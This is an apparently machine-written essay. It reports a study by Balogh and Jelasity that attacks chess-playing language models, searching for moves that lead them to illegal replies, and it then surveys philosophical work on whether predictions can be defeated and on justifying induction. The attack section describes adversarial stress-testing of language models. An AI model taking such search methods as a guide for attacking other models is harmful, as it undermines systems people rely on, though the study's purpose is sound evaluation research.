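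The models trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in games they had not been trained on. But these games resemble the training data, so a model could do well on them without having learned rules that apply in every position.

The attacker plays White and always makes legal moves, starting from a ten-move opening taken from the training games. Before each move, it tests every legal option on the model and records the probability of the model's most likely illegal reply. It then plays the option that makes this probability highest. The model replies with the move it considers most likely. The attack succeeds if this reply is illegal, which includes declaring the game over when it is not.

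Balogh and Jelasity played this attack from 1,000 openings against each model. They compared it with two other attacks, one that plays random legal moves and one that plays White's most probable legal move according to the model. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against models trained in the standard way.

| Training games and opening | Random moves | Model's favourite moves | Search for illegal replies |
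|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 95.4% | 41.9% | 99.6% |
| 10 million random games | 67.3% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human games | 10.7% | 28.7% | 38–39% |
| 16 million human games, after 30 random moves per player | 49.5% | 35.1% | 86.4% |

Most successful attacks in the study made a model produce an illegal move. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, however, roughly half of the successful attacks made it wrongly predict that the game was over.

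The model trained on human games looks much safer, but it fails far more often after random openings. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it has learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones, so play tends to stay close to familiar positions. Random openings lead to positions unlike those in the training data.

The rules of chess determine which answers are right, so this attacker cannot decide that, unlike the builder of a contrary sequence. A model that always gave a legal move would never lose, so each successful attack exposes a real error.

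For the same reason, randomising does not protect the model. When Balogh and Jelasity had each part of a move chosen at random from the model's four most likely options, the search's success rate against the standard model trained on human games rose to 65.4%, because the random choice made illegal moves more likely.

### Did the models learn the rules?

Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if it gives a legal reply after every legal sequence of moves, and they conclude that none of the 24 models is sound. One illegal reply is enough to prove that a model is not sound, but a failed search would not prove that it is, because another attack might succeed. They found the same kinds of failure in another 24 models built with LLaMA, a more recent design.

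A model that is not sound can still have learned something about the rules. A model that had learned nothing could hardly make legal moves more than 99% of the time. Larger training collections also made the models harder to attack. But the results are evidence against the claim that the models follow the rules in every position, and so are two further findings.

Some models were trained to give equal probability to all the legal options for each part of a move, instead of predicting the move someone actually played. These models usually lasted longer under attack. But many of those trained on large collections suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. How the pieces move does not change at that point, so these models had learned something that depended on the length of the game.

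Balogh and Jelasity also trained simple programs, called probes, to work out the position of every piece on the board from the numbers inside a model. When they trained a probe together with a model on a large collection, the probe identified the contents of nearly every square correctly. But training the two together barely made the model's moves more reliable.

They then used an attack that chose moves to make the probe as inaccurate as possible. When it led the model trained on human games with a probe into an illegal move, that move would have been legal on the board the probe reported in only 2.3% of cases. The model therefore usually contained enough information for a probe to show that the move was illegal, but apparently did not use it when predicting the move.

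## What the games imply for knowledge as prediction

A predictor can use all the information it has and still be wrong if the process it predicts responds to the announced prediction. This is a problem for the view that anyone who knows how a process works can say what it will do next. A chess model that contains the position of every piece can also output an illegal move, but it could do better by using the information it has.

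### A person who defies predictions

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes a "contrapredictive" chooser, who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option they get. Suppose a diner values fish at 10, soup at 7 and surprising the waiter at 4. If the waiter predicts fish, ordering fish is worth 10 and ordering soup is worth 11. If the waiter predicts soup, ordering soup is worth 7 and ordering fish is worth 14. The diner gains by defying either prediction, because surprising the waiter is worth more than the difference between the dishes.

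Scriven also assumes that the diner knows all the information the waiter uses and has time to work out what follows from it. If this information implied that the diner would order fish, the diner could infer this too and would order soup instead. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

This argument does not depend on anyone announcing a prediction. Psychologists already knew that announcing a prediction can spoil it, and they could answer by keeping theirs secret. Scriven grants that a secret prediction is still a prediction, but replies that in this case there is no correct one to keep secret.

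Scriven uses an experiment to argue that a person could defy even a predictor who knew everything about him. Someone guesses at random whether the person will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and the person turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. If the person defies ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched is only 1 in 1,024.

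It also seems that an onlooker could predict the diner by reversing the waiter's prediction. This works if the diner doesn't mind the onlooker predicting correctly. If the diner wants to defy both of them, two dishes are not enough, because the waiter and the onlooker can name different ones. In general, a person with n options can defy n − 1 predictors. And if the menu is long, the onlooker learns very little from knowing that the diner won't order the fish.

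Scriven concludes that determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, does not make everything predictable. He does not conclude that the diner's choice has no cause, and someone could explain it exactly afterwards. Learning more about people makes new predictions possible, but each time some remain impossible. He compares this to Gödel's theorem, in which strengthening a formal system always leaves some statement it cannot prove.

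### Enough time to finish

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven's argument assumes, without stating it, that the predictor and the avoider, their name for the contrapredictive person, can both have enough time at once. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor has enough time to calculate its prediction properly, and the avoider needs enough time to duplicate that calculation.

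How much calculation the predictor needs depends on how much the avoider does, and vice versa. If each needs 100 steps plus half the number the other has, both can finish when each has 200 steps. But if each needs one step more than the other has, they can't both finish. A predictor facing an avoider with 1,000 steps needs 1,001, the avoider then needs 1,002, and so on without end.

In the second case, one side always fails to finish. If the avoider doesn't finish, it never learns the prediction, and the predictor can be right. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think the two requirements are compatible, and they take Scriven's surprising conclusion as a reason to think they are not.

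Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider who can calculate for as long as necessary before choosing. If such an avoider is possible, so is a predictor with no time limit. If either finishes, the other can too, so their requirements are compatible. If the requirements are incompatible, both calculate for ever, which they deny is possible even in principle.

According to Brand and Dowe, this argument implicitly relies on Turing's result about programs that never finish. But the argument doesn't rule out contrary sequences. The majority rule needs few steps, however much its opponent calculates, so the opponent can easily finish simulating it. Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is some avoider it cannot predict, but they deny that Scriven has found a single avoider that no predictor could predict.

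### Predictions as physical events

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, remove the race between predictor and avoider by letting the avoider see the prediction. Suppose a computer must print 0 or 1 at noon to predict what a second machine will output at one o'clock. The second machine reads the printout and outputs the other number. A correct printout P would have to satisfy P = not-P, which neither number does. Unlimited information and speed would not help the computer, because the second machine only has to reverse one symbol.

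An infinitely fast predictor could still beat an avoider with limited speed by waiting until the avoider had no time left to react. The computer that turned on a red light less than 200 milliseconds before a person moved had this kind of advantage. Rummens and Cuypers think that an answer so late hardly counts as a prediction, so they set a deadline well before the action.

They also find a mistake in Scriven's conclusion. Suppose the computer prints 0 whenever it cannot find a consistent answer. The second machine will then output 1, and anyone who knows how both machines work can deduce this in advance. The information therefore does imply a correct prediction. Even the computer can deduce it, but if it prints 1 at noon, the second machine will output 0.

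Rummens and Cuypers distinguish "external" from "embedded" predictability. In the embedded case, the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe determine both the computer's printout P and the machine's action A. The printout is correct only if P = A, which nothing guarantees. In the external case, an imaginary observer outside the universe makes a separate prediction, P*, which affects nothing in the universe and can therefore always equal A.

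Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that the computer may store the correct prediction in its memory but be unable to reveal it without making it false. Answering at random or refusing to answer would still be a failure to predict. Rummens is replying to Victor Gijsbers, who traces the puzzle to questions that no program can decide. But in cases like this one, both the computer and an outside observer can work out the answer to every relevant question.

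Secrecy protects a prediction only if the other side can neither see it nor work it out. It works against a machine that only reads printouts, but would not help against Scriven's diner, who duplicates the calculation without reading anything.

Many responses to a prediction are less hostile and leave a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people react to it, as in Simon's example of an election forecast. Scriven objected that voters' reaction may jump at 50%. Suppose a candidate has 52% support but loses five points if he is forecast to win. He then loses with 47% if he is forecast to win and wins with 52% if he is forecast to lose, so neither forecast is correct. If he lost only one point, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

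### Counterpredictive devices

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore predict the entire future. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if this intelligence had to reveal its predictions to a box with a red and a green light. The box flashes red if it receives the prediction "green", and green if it receives "red". A simple deterministic program could control the box, so determinism does not rule it out.

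Ismael argues that even if determinism is true, nothing inside the universe can have the complete information Laplace imagined. In Newton's physics, a list of past events determines the next event only if the list is complete. No observer inside the universe can establish that it is, because an object missing from the list could always be about to interfere. In relativity, no influence travels faster than light, but what happens here in one second may depend on light that is now almost 300,000 kilometres away, so no record of past events available here can determine it.

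This explains why Laplace's intelligence could not be part of our universe, but the box would defeat it even without this limit. Rummens and Cuypers give their predictor unlimited information, and it still cannot print the right number. In a game between two computer programs, the code and the history may be all the information there is.

Ismael attributes the remaining difficulty to interference, meaning that the prediction is one of the causes of the event. If someone asks a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no", neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. Both are correct if the question is whether the answer is "yes".

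Ismael compares decisions to the second question. A person who decides to go for a walk cannot be wrong about having decided to, and can use the decision to predict where they will be in an hour. The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that people feel free because they generally cannot find out what they will decide any faster than by deciding. Ismael replies that a faster method would make no difference, because a person could look at its result and then decide otherwise.

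As Ismael notes, the philosopher Richard Holton uses the puzzle against fatalists, who think determinism should lead people to resign themselves to the future. A person's choice may follow from the past even though telling them beforehand what it will be would give them the chance to change it.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the puzzle has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. On his view, it shows only that nobody can predict something while also acting to disprove the prediction. That fairly describes a computer that has to hand its printout to a machine built to contradict it. But even an obvious exception disproves the claim that whoever has complete knowledge can always announce what will happen.

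### Two devices that infer each other

The physicist David Wolpert proved in 2008 that two devices cannot each infer the other's conclusions, under a definition of inference that covers observation and memory as well as prediction. The definition starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe. In each history, a device has a setup, such as the question someone has typed into it, and a conclusion, which is yes or no.

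Let X be the device's setup, Y its conclusion, and G some quantity in the world. The device infers G if, for every possible value g, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to "Is G equal to g?". That is, in every history where X = x, Y is yes when G = g and no otherwise.

Suppose device A infers the conclusion of device B. Then A must have a setup that correctly answers "Is B's conclusion yes?", so under that setup A's conclusion always matches B's. If B also infers A's conclusion, B must have a setup that correctly answers "Is A's conclusion no?", so under that setup B's conclusion is always the opposite of A's. Wolpert assumes that any setup of A can occur together with any setup of B, so both of these setups occur in some history, where the two conclusions would have to be both the same and different.

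The contradiction is a game of matching pennies in which both players are certain to win. More computing power would not remove the contradiction, because the definition sets no limit on computing power. A device also cannot infer its own conclusion, since one of its setups would have to make that conclusion the opposite of itself. Scriven had made a similar point about theology, that under certain conditions there can be at most one all-knowing god.

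The theorem still allows A to infer B's conclusions if B does not infer A's. It also allows both to be right every time in the actual history. It rules out only a guarantee that holds in every possible history, and most people don't require that much for knowledge.

### Finding the rule and predicting from it

A predictor can fail even when nothing responds to its answers, because finding the rule behind a sequence is a different task from predicting its symbols. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied learners that read a sequence and name a program for it. A learner may change its answer finitely many times but must eventually settle on a program that prints the whole sequence. Belot calls this task identification, and he calls predicting the next symbol extrapolation.

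Self-describing sequences are easy to identify because each begins with the number of a program that prints it. A learner that reads 00001 names program 4 and never has to change its answer. Yet no computable total predictor learns all of these sequences.

To predict the next symbol, a predictor would have to run program 4, but if the sequence is not self-describing, the program may never print that symbol. A total predictor must give an answer even then. The learner can name program 4 without running it.

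The opposite conversion, from predictor to learner, always works. If a total predictor makes only finitely many errors on a sequence, a learner can name the program that prints the history up to the most recent error and then follows the predictor's guesses. On 00111..., for example, the majority rule makes its last error in the fifth round. From then on, the learner can keep naming the program that prints 00111 and then follows the majority rule. So a learner can identify every class of sequences that a computable total predictor learns, as well as some that no such predictor learns.

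A result that Lenore and Manuel Blum proved in 1975 helps explain the difference. As Belot reports, the classes that fit on a computable list, which are the ones total predictors can learn, are exactly those whose sequences can be computed quickly in a certain sense. Roughly, a single computable time limit must give programs long enough to compute every sequence in the class, apart from finitely many symbols of each. A total predictor can use such a limit to decide when to stop running a program, while a learner that only names programs doesn't need one.

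In these results, a learner that has settled on a correct program can run it to predict every later symbol. But the learner may have no way to tell that it has settled, and a wrong program may never produce a prediction. Belot also mentions a result by Wiehagen that some classes are identifiable only if the learner is allowed to name programs that contradict the data it has already seen. Checking a program against the data can take forever, so a learner that always checks can identify fewer classes.

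A predictor can also succeed without settling on a rule. In 1983, John Case and Carl Smith studied learners that may keep changing programs forever, as long as every program they name is correct from some point on. They showed that such learners can learn some classes that no learner can learn by settling on one program.

These are also the classes that partial predictors can learn with finitely many failures. Given a partial predictor, in every round a learner can name the program "print the history so far, then follow the predictor's guesses". After the predictor's last failure, all of these programs are correct, though each has a different text. Conversely, a predictor can predict the next symbol by running the learner's latest program. A predictor may therefore predict every symbol after some point even though no computable method could settle on a single program for each sequence in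 the class.

A person may also know the rule but be unable to carry it out in time, as with the process that prints the product of two large primes and then the primes. This case is harder for the prediction-based account than the self-describing sequences, because the person can know that the rule is correct and still not know the next symbol.

### Justifying induction by comparison

If every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, it is unclear why anyone should trust a method that extends past patterns into the future. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that experience cannot justify this trust without assuming that the future will resemble the past, which is itself what needs justifying.

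In the twentieth century Hans Reichenbach proposed a weaker defence of induction. As Sterkenburg explains, he accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but tried to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible. His rule was to expect the frequency seen so far to continue. If the share of 1s in a sequence approaches a limit, the rule's estimates approach the same limit.

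Predictions can succeed even when the relative frequencies of the symbols have no limit. Suppose a sequence alternates between blocks of 0s and blocks of 1s, and each block is twice as long as the one before. Reichenbach's rule fails on this sequence because the frequencies never settle, but someone who notices the doubling can predict every later symbol.

Gerhard Schurz's "meta-induction" avoids this problem by applying induction to methods instead of events. A meta-inductivist looks at the predictions of all accessible rivals and decides how much to rely on each from its past record. A rival can use any method, including crystal gazing. Schurz claims that the meta-inductivist will predict nearly as well in the long run as the best accessible rival, whatever the world is like.

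Copying the rival with the best record does not achieve this. Suppose two rivals, A and B, are deceivers who predict correctly except when the meta-inductivist copies them. The meta-inductivist copies A when A and B have equal records.

| Round | Rival copied | A | B | Meta-inductivist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | B | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | A | wrong | right | wrong |
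| 4 | B | right | wrong | wrong |

Each rival is right half the time, and the meta-inductivist is always wrong. Schurz considered identifying such deceivers and refusing to copy them, but his more general solution is to announce an average of the rivals' predictions, weighted by their success. With two rivals whose records are almost equal, this average stays near one half. If the loss in each round is the distance between the announcement and the symbol, the meta-inductivist's total loss over 1,000 rounds is at most about 519, compared with 500 for each rival. The regret bound for weighted strategies guarantees this limit even if the rivals react to the weights.

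If predictions must be 0 or 1, a single meta-inductivist cannot predict an average. Schurz proposes using a group of meta-inductivists instead of randomising. For example, if the weighted average is 0.73, seven of ten members predict 1 and three predict 0, so the group's average prediction is 0.7. With ten members, this rounding never adds more than 0.05 to the average loss. An adversary can still make any one member wrong every time, but at least one member is right whenever the members disagree.

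Contrary sequences do not refute this kind of optimality. Suppose a meta-inductivist has access to 1,024 rivals and announces a weighted average. Over 1,000 rounds of its contrary sequence, its loss is at least 500. Since its regret is at most 59, even the best rival has a loss of at least 441. So no accessible rival does much better than a coin toss on that sequence, although a method outside the group may predict it perfectly.

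The guarantee for meta-induction does not by itself favour science over crystal gazing, so Schurz adds the empirical premise that inductive methods have been more successful than their rivals so far. The meta-inductivist therefore gives inductive methods the most weight now. Schurz argues that this reasoning is not circular, because the guarantee does not assume that the future will resemble the past.

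### Which rivals count

In two articles, from 2019 and 2020, Sterkenburg finds that Schurz's argument comes close to justifying induction but proves less than it may seem to. The argument depends on the premise that there is something like a single scientific method with a clearly better record than the alternatives. It also justifies sticking with that method only for now, since the meta-inductivist would abandon the method if a rival built up a better record.

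Sterkenburg's main challenge is that Schurz's guarantee covers a fixed, finite set of rival methods, but people keep inventing new ones. The argument therefore needs a kind of optimality that still holds as the set grows. One way to compare the meta-inductivist fairly with a new method is to count only the rounds since that method was added. If new methods are added slowly, the average regret can still tend to zero.

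It cannot do so for every growing set. If the number of rivals doubled every round, there would soon be enough to include one for each possible sequence. Whatever the sequence, one rival would then have a perfect record, but nobody could know in advance which one. Against fair coin tosses, the meta-inductivist would expect to lose at least half a point per round more than this rival.

Sterkenburg points out that the mixture of all computable predictors is not itself computable. If possible methods must be computable, the mixture cannot be the best possible method.

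A prediction method can still be justified relative to a set of methods. Sterkenburg calls a similar position the "Bayesian establishment view". On this view, rationality determines how people should learn from data given their starting assumptions, but nothing can justify those assumptions absolutely. Schurz's guarantee adds to this view because it holds on every sequence, even if no method in the set suits the world. But the best of the accessible methods may still predict badly.

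### Conditional predictions

Defenders of the prediction-based account can limit it to cases where the predictor makes no difference to the outcome. As Rummens and Cuypers note, astronomers who calculate Jupiter's orbit can ignore the gravitational effect of their own calculations. On this version, knowing how Jupiter moves means being able to predict its motion when the predictor's effect can be ignored. The restriction excludes little of astronomy but much of social life. As Ismael points out, election forecasts affect who votes, and stock traders use other people's predictions to decide what to do.

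Where predictions do affect the outcome, defenders of knowledge as prediction can appeal to conditional predictions. Someone who understands Ismael's box can correctly say that it will flash red if they announce green, and green if they announce red. The keys example has the same form, because knowing that the keys are in a pocket means predicting what one would feel if one reached for them.

The table compares this box with two others. One copies the announcement, like a "fatalist" mechanism that Rummens and Cuypers describe, and the other always flashes green.

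| Box | After "green" | After "red" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | red | green | none |
| Copies | green | red | both |
| Ignores announcements | green | green | "green" |

A successful announcement is poor evidence of knowledge, since a predictor who knows nothing about the copying box is right every time and one who knows everything about the contrary box is wrong every time. Passing a calibration test is also poor evidence, because an ignorant forecaster can do it. However, someone who can fill in the right row of the table knows how the box works.

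This reply works for the contrary box, but a person can defy conditional predictions too. Suppose the waiter gives the diner a card that reads "If I say fish, you will order soup", then says "fish", and the diner orders fish to spite the card. The waiter could have predicted this by treating the card as part of the announcement. The waiter may know how a contrary diner would respond to any card, but cannot give the diner a card that correctly predicts their response to it.

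A contrary sequence fixed in advance needs a different reply, because the predictions cannot change it. The majority rule is wrong in every round of 101010..., but a defender of knowledge as prediction can reply that the rule contains no knowledge of the pattern. A person who knows the pattern can stop using the rule and predict every symbol correctly.

If the person's new method is also a computable total predictor, another computable sequence defeats it, as Scriven's comparison with Gödel suggests. Someone could teach the person that sequence too. So although every such method misses some pattern, no particular computable pattern has to remain unpredictable to everyone.

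Because of the self-describing sequences, defenders of knowledge as prediction must allow that an ability to predict can rest on a method that sometimes gives no answer. A learner with the right program can then count as able to predict a sequence, even if the same method would run forever on other sequences. This concession is reasonable, since a person can know the way home without knowing the way around every city.

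The product of two large primes is a harder case for the view that knowledge is prediction. Defenders of the view can say that someone who knows the rule could predict the primes with enough time. But if being able to predict in principle is enough for knowledge, a person can know how a process works without ever being able to say what comes next. If knowledge requires predicting in time, someone who knows exactly how the process works does not count as knowing it.

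Conditional predictions also don't justify induction, because someone still has to learn how a system responds. A predictor makes one announcement per round and sees only the response to that announcement. If it always says "green", it can observe a thousand red flashes and still have no direct evidence of what the box does after "red". A meta-inductivist who compares rival accounts of the box has the same problem, because an account that is wrong only about "red" will have a perfect record until someone says "red".
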